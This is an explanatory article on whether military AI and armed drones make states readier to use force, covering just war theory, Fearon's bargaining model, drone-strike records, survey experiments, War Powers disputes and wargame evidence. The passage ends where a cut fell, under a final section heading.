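# Does AI make wars easier to start and harder to stop? The argument of August 2026 and its evidence

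## What was argued in August 2026?

Military artificial intelligence is software that helps armed forces find targets, plan operations and steer weapons. Its spread has revived an old question in the ethics of war, whether a weapon that protects the side using it also makes that side more willing to fight. On 14 August 2026 the American magazine Foreign Policy published an article on this question. Its authors argued that AI and autonomous weapons make leaders more willing to use force, distance them from the people they harm, and make conflicts harder to control. They concluded that just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when and how states may fight, would have to adapt.

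Two news sites summarised the article within four days, and the claims below come from their summaries. The Ukrainian site Glavcom published *Штучний інтелект ускладнив контроль над сучасними війнами* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence has complicated control over modern wars") on 17 August. Dirk Kruin's Dutch summary, *AI maakt oorlog makkelijker om te beginnen* (2026), appeared on Welingelichte Kringen a day later. Both retell the same article, so the Dutch summary adds no independent support for its argument. Neither gives the authors' names.

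According to Glavcom's summary, wars become easier to start and harder to control. The headline of Kruin's summary instead calls them harder to stop, but the text below it describes fighting that escalates (grows in intensity or scope) before anyone can step in, and doesn't discuss how wars end. Controlling a war and ending it are different problems, because a war can escalate sharply and end within a week, or stay at the same level for years.

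### Going to war and fighting it

Jus ad bellum, one of the two main parts of just war theory, concerns whether going to war is justified. In Glavcom's list of the classical conditions, a war must respond to an act of aggression, proceed from right intentions and have the backing of a lawful authority. It must also be a last resort, after reasonable peaceful options have run out, and have a real prospect of ending in a just peace. A Catholic version, which War on the Rocks sets out and which the Pope called "outdated" in 2026, adds proportionality, which requires that the war as a whole not cause greater evils than it prevents.

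Suppose a neighbour's troops seize a border village. The government that lost it has a just cause for war. But war is not yet a last resort if the government has ignored the neighbour's offer to withdraw in return for talks. And if recapturing a village of three hundred people would probably kill tens of thousands, war would be disproportionate even after talks had failed.

Jus in bello concerns how the parties may fight once war has begun. They may not attack civilians directly, they must take extra care to reduce the risk to civilians, and the force they use must be in proportion to the military aim. For example, a commander who wants to destroy an ammunition depot beside an apartment block may not aim at the block. She must also ask whether the deaths there would be excessive relative to the depot's military value, and whether a smaller munition would do. Her answers do not depend on who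 started the war, so an army that is right to defend the village may still be wrong to shell the apartment block.

Most ethical writing about drones and targeting software deals with the conduct of war, with questions such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a farmer. The central concern in the August Foreign Policy article is that these tools also change the earlier decision about whether to fight at all.

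### Three kinds of technology

Both summaries describe a priest's visit to a Ukrainian drone unit near Zaporizhzhia in Holy Week of 2026. He blessed an attack drone, the "Hara", before it flew towards the Russian lines. Glavcom notes that the Hara still needed a human operator. It is a remotely piloted drone, which a person flies and fires from a distance. The scene therefore illustrates remote control rather than machine choice, which the authors expect in newer models.

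An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. On 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones flew at Zaporizhzhia with no operator controlling them. Their developers had trained the software to target fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians who were running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes this as the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, although the civilians were not the target. A month later the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that machines were close to targeting people by themselves. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that a swarm of ten drones had already killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in 2024, probably the first deaths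 of this kind. People chose the place and time of the attack but left the choice of targets to the software. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area selected for the attack.

A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. In the 2026 US war on Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American planners used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages. US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in that war, including targets that software did not help to rank. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate handwritten decision trees; recent ones learn from data. One of their examples,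 MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors and social media posts, picks out vehicles and buildings, and alerts users when a condition they have set is met.

The borders between the three are less clear than the definitions suggest. Tan (2026) begins *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* by observing that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A drone with "last mile" guidance shows why. A pilot flies it most of the way, and software steers it through the final stretch after the radio link fails. The drone is autonomous in the sense used here if the software looks for any tank in the area, but not if the pilot had already picked out a particular tank, because then a person selected the target. The drones in these two cases might look identical from the outside.

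Wood and colleagues conclude from this variety that critics should name the system they have in mind, because an objection to one type of military AI will not always apply to another. The August article, at least as the summaries relay it, moves between drones, autonomous weapons and "AI" without always naming the specific system.

### The argument in six claims

1. Lower cost to one's own side lowers the threshold for using force, meaning how much provocation or expected gain leaders need before they order military action. War has always cost governments soldiers' lives, political support, equipment and money. A state that can attack with drones, digital systems and remotely controlled weapons exposes fewer of its own people. Leaders who expect a fast, precise operation with few losses may then abandon diplomacy earlier.

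2. Distance weakens restraint. In Glavcom's account, military AI on both sides of the Pacific inserts more and more technical links between the person who decides and the strike itself. The authors tie this to rivalry between great powers, which, like the technology, allows those who gain from a conflict to keep away from its consequences. A writer in the Catholic magazine Commonweal makes the same point independently, while conceding that catapults and javelins already let warriors kill from safety.

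3. Machine speed removes time for judgement. Decisions about life and death need what the authors call a "moral time-space", in which people can weigh doubts, check information and consider civilian casualties. At machine speed that space shrinks. A recognition error, bad intelligence or an automatic counter-reaction could then lead to escalation before diplomats or commanders are able to intervene.

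4. Responsibility blurs. In a conventional attack a commander gives an order and a soldier carries it out. When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, Welingelichte Kringen lists five candidates for the blame: the soldier who activated it, the commander who approved its use, the programmer, the company that supplied the software and the government that bought it. The extreme case is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly answer for it.

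5. Precision does not cure any of this. The authors accept that AI can make strikes more accurate. They hold that it makes the use of force more likely all the same, and that an accurate machine still lacks mercy and doubt.

6. Just war theory and military practice must therefore adapt. The authors want to rethink the theory, not to scrap it, and they do not ask for a general ban on military AI.

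The claims about cost, distance and speed describe what leaders, soldiers and machines do, so evidence could show them to be wrong. For instance, states with large drone fleets might turn out to use force no more often than similar states without them. Cost and distance need separate tests because low cost and emotional distance can each occur without the other. A president may grieve over every enemy death in an operation that risks few of his own troops.

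The claims about responsibility and precision are partly factual and partly moral. Investigators can find out who activated a weapon and what its software did, but whether it is fair to blame the soldier who trusted it is a moral question. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* in Ethics & International Affairs, treats responsibility in warfare as a human matter regardless of the weapons used, which would make blurred responsibility more a failure of institutions than a property of machines. Likewise, researchers can measure accuracy, but no measurement settles whether killing without the capacity for mercy is worse than killing with it. The final claim is entirely moral and political. It assumes that the existing criteria cannot deal with the dangers described in the other five claims, which those claims do not establish. Someone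 could accept that drones tempt leaders into war and reply that the rule of last resort already condemns such wars.

The wording also shifts from "using force" to "war". A single drone strike on a militia camp is a use of force, but few people would call it a war. Evidence that cheap weapons lead to more strikes would support the claim about the threshold for using force, but it would not show whether they lead to more wars.

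### What the authors propose

According to Glavcom, an updated doctrine should restore the balance between the benefits and drawbacks of fighting and tie actions more closely to their consequences. One way is to build protections for civilians into a system before it enters service, rather than look for culprits afterwards, when the blame tends to fall on soldiers who merely trusted their equipment. Welingelichte Kringen reports five conditions: a human takes the final decision on lethal force; investigators can reconstruct afterwards how the system worked; designers, commanders and users remain demonstrably responsible; engineers build in protections for civilians; and governments do not let the appearance of a quick, risk-free military solution crowd out diplomacy.

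Four of these five conditions govern how armed forces design and use weapons. Only the one about diplomacy addresses the threshold for going to war, which is central to the argument, and it is closer to an appeal than a rule. A government that put a human in charge of every strike and kept perfect records could still wage war with drones while risking few of its own soldiers' lives.

The condition about the final decision has a further difficulty, which varies with the technology. Pilots of remote drones already meet the condition. So, formally, do officers who approve targets from a decision-support system, even hundreds in a day. Whether an autonomous weapon meets it depends on what counts as the decision. The condition excludes very little if launching the Bakhmut swarm at a chosen field was enough. If a person must approve each target, the condition rules out autonomous weapons by definition,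 and the authors' refusal to call for a general ban covers less than it first appears to.

The first five claims vary in the same way with the kind of system:

| Claim | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | The pilot sits far from the target, so the attacker risks fewer lives | The same, and the attacker needs fewer trained pilots | The software takes nobody out of danger; at most it makes a plan look quick and cheap |
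| Distance | The pilot is far away but can watch the target on camera | Nobody has to see the people whom the weapon hits | The commander sees a ranked list, while the crew that strikes may be close by |
| Speed | The pilot decides at a human pace | The last human judgement may come at launch | A person decides, but a flood of recommendations can shorten the review |
| Responsibility | Pilot and commander answer for the strike, much as with a crewed aircraft | No person chose the particular victim | A named person approved the strike, perhaps through automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking |
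| Precision | A pilot who sees a child can break off | The weapon attacks whatever fits its pattern, as with the fuel canisters in Zaporizhzhia | A correct identification does not settle whether the attack is proportionate |

The claim about cost is strongest for machines that keep soldiers out of danger, which don't need AI. Armed forces have flown remotely piloted drones for more than two decades, so the claim can be tested against that record. The claim about speed has no such record because it depends on weapons and software that are only now entering service.

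## Why would cheaper war mean more war?

### Who pays for a war

The claim that cheaper war means more war rests on an older idea, that people who have to fight and pay for a war are slow to start one. Immanuel Kant made the classic case for this in his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace* (translated by Jonathan Bennett, 2010). Kant argued that the citizens of a republic decide whether to go to war, and they know that they will have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt, so they will be "very cautious about getting into such a dangerous game". He thought a monarch who treats the state as his property can declare war for the most trivial reasons, because he gives up neither his hunting nor his country houses. Kant used "republic" to mean representative government with separate legislative and executive powers, but later writers usually apply his argument to democracies.

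Kant also saw that a government can escape this restraint without changing its constitution. He wanted to forbid states to borrow for conflicts with one another, because credit lets a ruler fight long before taxpayers have to pay. In the August argument, armed machines weaken the restraint by reducing the risk of death, much as loans weaken it by delaying taxes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, published the same argument about military robots in 2019.

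Two qualifications follow from Kant's reasoning. Machines remove only one of his four burdens, the fighting. Citizens still have to pay for the machines, repair the damage and carry the debt. Machines should also matter most where citizens' losses restrain leaders now, and matter little under a king who never cared how many soldiers he lost.

### Why low cost alone does not cause war

Even a cheap war costs more than a settlement with the same result. The political scientist James Fearon built his theory of war on this point. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why two governments that both know fighting will be costly don't agree beforehand on the kind of terms that would end it.

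Suppose that states A and B both claim a province, and let x be the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins the whole province with probability p, and otherwise B keeps all of it. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, counting deaths, money and political trouble. Both are measured relative to the province's value, so a cA of 0.10 means that these costs are as bad for A as losing a tenth of the province. The same number of deaths therefore means a higher cA when A cares less about the province.

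On average, war gives A its chance of victory minus its costs, p - cA, and gives B 1 - p - cB. A therefore prefers any settlement in which its share, x, is greater than p - cA. B receives 1 - x, so it prefers to settle if 1 - x is greater than 1 - p - cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any split between p - cA and p + cB to war. This bargaining range has a width of cA + cB.

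With p at 0.6 and both costs at 0.10, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war runs from 0.50 to 0.70. If both costs fall to 0.02, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62. As long as fighting costs each side something, there is a peaceful deal that both prefer to war. Fearon needs only modest assumptions for this result: there is one true probability of victory, the parties can divide the province or compensate each other, and neither leader likes to gamble for its own sake. So low cost can't fully explain a war. Something must also stop the two sides from finding the deal or trusting it.

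### One demand and an unknown cost

One such obstacle is that governments know their own willingness to fight better than their rivals do. Asking them doesn't help much, because a state that would rather back down than fight benefits from pretending otherwise. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

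In Fearon's model, A makes a single demand for a share of the province, and B either accepts or fights. If A knows B's cost, it demands p + cB, which B just prefers to fighting, so there is no war however small cA is. If A instead knows only that B's cost lies between 0 and C, with every value equally likely, its demand is p + d, where d is what A asks for beyond its chance of victory.

1. B fights if war gives it more than accepting does, that is, if 1 - p - cB is greater than 1 - p - d. This happens when cB is less than d.
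2. Since every value of cB between 0 and C is equally likely, the chance that B fights is d/C.
3. A receives p + d if B accepts and p - cA if B fights. Weighting each by its probability gives A an average of p + d - d(d + cA)/C.
4. A gains by raising d until the slope of that expression, 1 - (2d + cA)/C, reaches zero. Its best choice is d = (C - cA)/2.
5. A's best demand is therefore p + (C - cA)/2, and the chance of war, d/C, is (1 - cA/C)/2.

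If cA is at least as large as C, A asks for no more than p and B never fights. Fearon proved more generally that, under many other patterns of uncertainty, some risk of war remains whenever A's own costs are small enough.

Asking for more could get A a better settlement, but it also raises the chance that B refuses. If B refuses, A loses the extra share it asked for and also bears cA. A lower cA makes a refusal less damaging, so A asks for more. The table shows this for p = 0.6, using illustrative numbers.

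| Case | cA | C | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides risk their soldiers | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 25% |
| Only A replaces soldiers with machines | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 45% |
| Both sides' costs fall by four fifths | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 25% |
| Both sides' costs fall by the same amount, 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 42% |
| B's defensive machines make attack costlier | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 10% |

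When only A's war gets cheaper, the risk of war nearly doubles. A also demands more, so B gives up more of the province even when there is no war, an effect that a count of wars would miss. If war cost A nothing, the risk would rise only to 50%, because B would still accept A's demand half the time.

When war becomes less costly for both sides, the risk in this model stays the same only if cA and C fall in proportion, as they do between the first and third rows. If both sides save the same absolute amount, the ratio of cA to C falls and the risk rises to 42%. C also measures how unsure A is about B, so it could stay high even as B's true costs fell if outsiders found the new weapons' effects hard to judge. Lower costs are dangerous in this model when they belong to A, the side making demands. If only B acquires the machines, cutting C to 0.10 while A's cost stays at 0.10, the risk disappears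 because A now has as much to lose as the most reluctant B it might face.

The chance of victory doesn't appear in the formula for war because a stronger A asks for more and B concedes more. That result depends on the set-up. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the American research organisation's graduate school, models major powers confronting each other over a third country. In that model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering economic costs or increasing the political benefits of fighting. The dissertation treats none of these effects as guaranteed.

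Fearon's model also starts with a dispute already under way. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, consider which disputes states take up. A state is willing to fight when its chance of winning times the value of the prize exceeds the cost. If a state has an 80% chance of winning fishing rights it values at 10, its expected gain is 8, so it would fight a war that costs 3 but not one that costs 12. States with autonomous weapons may therefore issue threats over minor matters they used to leave alone, and the number of wars could rise even if the risk of war in each dispute stayed the same.

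The two political scientists expect this mainly where a strong state faces a weak one. If the opponent can still bomb the attacker's cities, the attacker still risks heavy losses, however few soldiers it sends to the front. They also identify an effect that could make war less likely, which is that the weaker side is less likely to mistake a threat for a bluff if the stronger side can carry it out with few losses. They doubt that this settles the matter, because strong states would then rely more on their reputation for following through, and a government guarding its reputation may fight over something it would otherwise have let go.

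### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes two clear-headed governments that can keep a bargain and that feel the costs of war as their countries do. If any of these assumptions fails, the width of the bargaining range, cA + cB, starts to matter, because a wider range leaves more room for mistakes and temptations before they lead to war. Machines that cut both sides' costs narrow the range, even when they cut them in proportion.

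Overconfidence is the simplest case. Suppose A puts its chance of victory at 60% and B puts its own at 50%. They can't both be right, since the two add up to 110%. With costs of 0.10 each, A will settle for anything above 0.50 of the province and B for anything above 0.40. Those shares add up to 0.90, so they can still agree. With costs of 0.02 each, A insists on 0.58 and B on 0.48, which add up to more than the whole province. Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put his country's chances at 50%. Japan could not correct the Russians without giving away its plans, and they would not have believed it anyway.

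New military technology is a likely source of such errors. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes an early "hype" period when users believe a technology works better than it does. Later the error can reverse, and people distrust systems that have become reliable. Horowitz is writing about AI in nuclear forces, but a general who has watched impressive drone trials and never used drones against a prepared enemy could likewise overestimate them.

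Leaders may also gain personally from a war, through popularity or a firmer hold on office. Fearon mentions such gains as very important in practice but leaves them out of his model. They are easy to add. If fighting brings A's leader a personal gain worth 0.05 of the province, a war that costs 0.10 still leaves the leader 0.05 worse off. If the cost falls to 0.02, the leader comes out 0.03 ahead and will accept no less than 0.63. B, if its own cost is also 0.02, will concede no more than 0.62, so there is no deal even though neither side has misjudged anything. A's leader is then in the position of Kant's monarch, but may be an elected leader whose voters have stopped paying attention because no soldiers are dying.

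When striking first brings an advantage, cheaper war can also leave no bargain that both sides would keep. Suppose A wins 65% of the time if it strikes first and 55% if B does. A will attack if its share is below 0.65 minus its cost of war, and B will attack if A's share is above 0.55 plus B's cost. With costs of 0.10 each, any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65 keeps the peace. With costs of 0.02 each, A needs at least 0.63 and B will allow at most 0.57, so no share does. Both would still prefer some settlement to war, but at least one would be tempted to break it. Sterbenz and Trager think that autonomous weapons could make first strikes more attractive, because they act faster than people and might disable an opponent's forces at the outset. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage had ever caused a war by itself. Even in 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value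 of striking first, he thought that it mainly aggravated other problems.

Expected shifts in power create a similar problem. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. A declining rival may then prefer to fight now, and in Fearon's model it does when the expected decline is large relative to its own costs of war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of the Russian army for this reason. Powell (2006) attributes several kinds of bargaining breakdown to large, rapid changes in the distribution of power. An arms industry that could produce hundreds of thousands of autonomous weapons might cause such a change and also make a preventive war cheaper to fight.

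The model treats the costs of war as fixed, but in a real war the enemy can raise them, which weakens the August argument. War still costs money when no soldiers die, and *Blood and robots* (Gartzke 2019) points out that a society that loses its industry and infrastructure suffers even if nobody is killed. An opponent who can't reach the attacker's soldiers will look for other targets, and Gartzke fears that these will often be civilians. He concludes that a costless war tends not to stay costless. Leaders who foresee this have less reason to lower the threshold for using force, but those who don't will underestimate the costs of the wars they start. Gartzke still expects the net effect to be more frequent but less decisive conflict, partly because a state that risks only machines reveals little about how much it is willing to suffer, which also affects how wars end.

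### Can the same machines deter attack?

The last row of the table provides the best counterargument to the threshold claim. If B lines its coast with cheap autonomous boats and drones that can sink landing ships, A's cost of attacking rises from 0.10 to 0.16 and the chance of war drops from 25% to 10%. Better defences would also lower A's chance of winning, so A would demand less. Fearon's analysis of first strikes supports the same conclusion, since an advantage for the defender enlarges the set of agreements that both sides will keep.

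*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by four RAND researchers, gave the fullest version of the reply in 2025. Its six ways include lower costs of aggression, shifts in power, preventive attacks and accidents. The researchers still judge that AI is unlikely to set off a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons deter aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further checks. Fearon himself makes the nuclear part of this case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not count on destroying a nuclear rival's weapons in a single strike. It could never rehearse the attack, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems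 from outside networks. Invading such a rival would remain far too dangerous, however few soldiers the attacker put at risk, so cA in the model would stay enormous.

Horowitz adds in 2026 that this depends on how confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate after an attack. The less confident it is, the more reason it has to use AI in risky ways. He acknowledges that the evidence is still too thin for an empirical test. Karl Mueller, one of the four RAND researchers, warns in the same volume as Fearon's chapter that beliefs can matter more than capabilities, because a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike may attack to prevent it.

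These arguments are convincing for invasions of nuclear powers and other wars that could ruin the attacker. They apply much less to a raid on a militia or a strike on a state that cannot hit back, where Sterbenz and Trager expect the largest effect.

The reply also depends on the machines being used only for defence. A drone that can destroy a tank on the defender's side of the border can also destroy one on the other side, and a swarm that wears down an invading force could also overwhelm air defences before an invasion. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and RAND colleagues (2026), advises the American military to use AI for mass, deception and resilience to cyberattack, all of which are as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Even a purely defensive system can embolden a state, because a state that expects to shoot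 down the retaliation risks less by striking first.

Deterrence and readiness to fight can be closely linked. The RAND dissertation recommends that the United States improve its prospects of success and lower its costs of mobilising, so that rivals believe it would defend a third country. If this works, rivals become less willing to use force because American leaders would find it easier to go to war.

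## Have drones made states readier to use force?

Remotely piloted drones offer the closest test of the threshold claim. *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that armed drones may lower political thresholds for using force because they seem less risky to the government that flies them.

### Strikes outside declared wars

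*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) recounts that in 2002 President George W. Bush authorised the first known killing of this kind, of an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen. R&D World, a trade magazine, counts about 50 such strikes between 2001 and 2008, or roughly six a year, and about 450 between 2009 and 2014, or roughly 75 a year. Most hit the tribal areas of Pakistan. The strikes have continued under later presidents. In the summer of 2026 Commonweal reported that the United States had dropped Biden-era limits on drone strikes in Somalia, and that one attack there had killed at least twelve civilians, eight of them children. The Trump administration has not admitted any civilian deaths.

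These numbers fit the threshold claim, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the United States wanted to kill more militants and used the best tool it had. The political scientist Sarah Kreps believes that drones did lower the threshold. In lecture slides, Kreps counts more than 500 strikes outside armed battlefields since September 2001 and asks whether the United States would have sent special forces or crewed F-16s 500 times instead. Drones added only the attacks that it would not have made by those other means, which could be 50 or 450, and nobody can observe the actual number.

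Part of the appeal of drones may lie in what they can see and hit, as well as in keeping pilots safe. After al-Qaeda attacked American embassies in 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at targets in Sudan and Afghanistan, and then stopped. Cruise missiles have no pilots to lose either, so the safety of American personnel was evidently not enough to produce a long campaign. Drones can also circle over a place for hours, identify a person and wait for a moment to strike. The comparison is weak, though, because the attacks of September 2001 came before the drone campaign and made American leaders far more willing to use any weapon against al-Qaeda.

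### Do voters mind less?

Experiments can change the weapon and keep everything else the same, which the historical record can't do. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) gave Americans a mock news story about al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen whose members planned attacks on the United States. They randomly assigned each reader a version in which the United States would attack the camps with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Readers then rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". The researchers ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 adults and repeated it with 1,202 people from Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk.

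Readers supported drone strikes and attacks by crewed aircraft about equally, and were slightly less supportive of sending paratroopers. In the representative sample, the odds that a reader gave the strongest level of support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. If 40% of the drone group had given that answer, about 32% of the paratrooper group would have. In the online sample, the odds were 35% to 37% lower. Readers expected more American casualties from the ground attack, but they didn't expect it to fail more often or kill more civilians, which suggests that the soldiers' safety explained the difference.

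McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, later undermined even this modest result. They pointed out that leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in special danger, so people who read that the president has chosen drones may guess at other facts about the conflict and respond to those. In three new experiments, participants read that the choice between drones and ground troops was made because of the weather, and support for the attack no longer differed between the two.

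Both sets of experiments concern an attack on people plotting to kill Americans, which many respondents supported whatever the weapon. The enemy in both also poses little threat to modern aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke argue that the imbalance of power makes force politically easy to use in such cases, and that drones would matter to voters mainly when a crewed aircraft would be in real danger.

A 2016 survey experiment fits that prediction. For *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked about sending aircraft into disputed territory with a 50% chance that the other side would shoot them down. Almost 52% of the 259 American respondents approved of sending drones, and markedly fewer approved of sending crewed aircraft. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant among 656 people interested in security policy,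 nearly half of whom had served in the military, and among 263 members of the Indian public.

The leaders who order strikes may misjudge what voters will accept. Walsh and Schulzke review research showing that American policymakers widely believe the public won't tolerate military deaths, although the evidence from opinion polls is mixed. A president who shares that belief will feel freer to use drones, even if most voters would have accepted the risk to troops. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites studies in which American presidents and national security officials were more willing to support deploying drones than crewed aircraft.

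The public may care more about deaths on the other side than the August argument implies. In an earlier experiment by Walsh, described in Lawfare, some participants read that a raid would cause about 25 American casualties, and others read that a drone strike would kill civilians. The prospect of civilian deaths seemed to reduce support more.

### War without "hostilities"

American law contains a version of Kant's restraint. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 as the Vietnam War was ending, requires the president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves. The resolution doesn't define "hostilities". In 2011 the United States joined an air campaign in Libya, and Congress had not voted to authorise it by the sixtieth day, 20 May.

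Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this before the Senate in his testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (2011). He argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the exposure of American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. No American had died, and Libyan troops were not exchanging fire with Americans. The limited means included strikes by Predator drones.

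Critics replied that the second limit partly followed from the choice of weapon. Slate (2011) observed that Libyan soldiers could not exchange fire with drones at 15,000 feet or kill pilots who were not aboard. The Center for Constitutional Rights, an American legal advocacy group, objected that Koh's reasoning would let a president wage war with Predators or long-range bombers without asking Congress. Koh answered that all four limits had to apply at the same time. But according to Government Executive's *Senators, administration clash over Libya operations* (2011), he conceded that technology such as drones might be a reason to rewrite the law.

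Presidents had avoided the 60-day limit long before they had armed drones. Koh listed the precedents. In Grenada in 1983, the Reagan administration did not acknowledge hostilities even though nearly twenty Americans had died, and ground combat in Somalia ten years later killed more than two dozen. The American Prospect noted that crewed American warplanes also struck Libyan air defences about 60 times. Drones made an old argument more plausible, and because the operation had begun in March, the argument was used to continue the use of force rather than to start it.

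The Trump administration used the argument again in 2025. On 2 September American forces began to attack boats in the Caribbean that they accused of carrying drugs, and the 60-day limit ran out in early November. A senior official told the Washington Examiner (*Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*, 2025) that drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American, and that the law had only ever applied to putting American service members in danger. By then the strikes had killed more than 60 people, and Commonweal puts the dead in the hundreds by the summer of 2026. *Guilt by Association*, from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, identifies Libya as the most direct precedent.

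Koh had also relied on a supporting role in a NATO mission with a United Nations mandate. The boat strikes had neither, so the argument for them depended much more on the safety of American personnel. This is the clearest case of what worries critics. The law requires a vote when the country's own forces are in danger, so weapons that remove the danger let the president avoid the vote. It is uncertain whether Congress would have stopped either operation.

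### When a drone goes down

Drones may affect how a state responds to losing an aircraft, as well as the decision to attack, because a drone has no crew on board. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 1969, when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people, the United States began a massive military mobilisation.

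Such incidents differ in more than the presence of a crew, so Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, designed wargames in which only that changed. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell in a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. In the scenario, a Katunian missile brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. The aircraft was a Predator drone in four teams' games and an MC-12 in the other three, where all four crew members died. The teams had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

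None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Players in these games made jokes, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and an army colonel in one of those games announced that the gloves were off. Two of the three teams sent forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies.

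Seven games is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. They chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

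Several players in the games worried that not responding to the loss of a drone would invite more attacks, perhaps on aircraft with crews, and one team threatened to use force if it lost another. Lin-Greenberg expects a state to become less restrained if it loses many drones, and sooner if its fleet is small. All his players were planning for the United States, and none had to face voters.

A real crisis followed much the same pattern as the games. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The United States prepared a retaliatory strike, but President Trump called it off, and American forces carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump reportedly considered the strike out of proportion to the loss of a machine. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The World's *Ladder theory part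 I* (2022) concludes that the absence of a crew kept the incident from opening a broader war. Leaders seldom explain their decisions so plainly, but Trump was speaking in public and may have had other reasons. The quarrel continued, and the United States went to war with Iran in 2026.

The crisis began with Iran's decision to fire, and people are more willing to fire at drones than at crewed aircraft. In the CNAS survey, 72% of the American respondents approved of shooting down another country's drone over disputed territory, against 45% for a crewed aircraft. If the other country had already shot down an American drone, 23% approved of shooting down the next aircraft it sent, against 64% if the lost aircraft had been crewed. Lin-Greenberg agrees that drones are more likely to be fired on, and reports another wargame in which players were more willing to attack a drone because they expected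 a mild response.

So there are two opposite effects. In *Game of Drones*, an earlier version of the research, Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make conflicts between states more frequent and less intense. Rough arithmetic with the CNAS figures shows how these effects might balance if we treat the approval rates as the chances that governments would actually act.

1. A drone sent into disputed territory would have a 72% chance of being shot down, and its loss a 23% chance of provoking retaliation. Multiplying the two gives about 17%.
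2. For a crewed aircraft the chances would be 45% and 64%, which gives about 29%.
3. The first state would therefore have to send about 1.7 times as many drones as it would have sent crewed aircraft before drones caused more retaliation overall.

These answers are opinions, not probabilities, and the balance could differ elsewhere. The Indian respondents were much more willing than the Americans to retaliate even over a drone, and the presence of a crew made no statistically significant difference to their answers. CNAS suggests that people who have lived with the conflict over Kashmir may be more used to such clashes.

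The restraint applies only to the state that loses a drone. A state whose citizens die in a drone strike has as much reason for anger as if a crewed aircraft had dropped the bomb. The restraint also has no effect when the target is a militia that can't shoot down a drone, so in Somalia or the tribal areas of Pakistan, nothing offsets whatever drones do to make attacks more frequent.

### Buying drones and threatening with them

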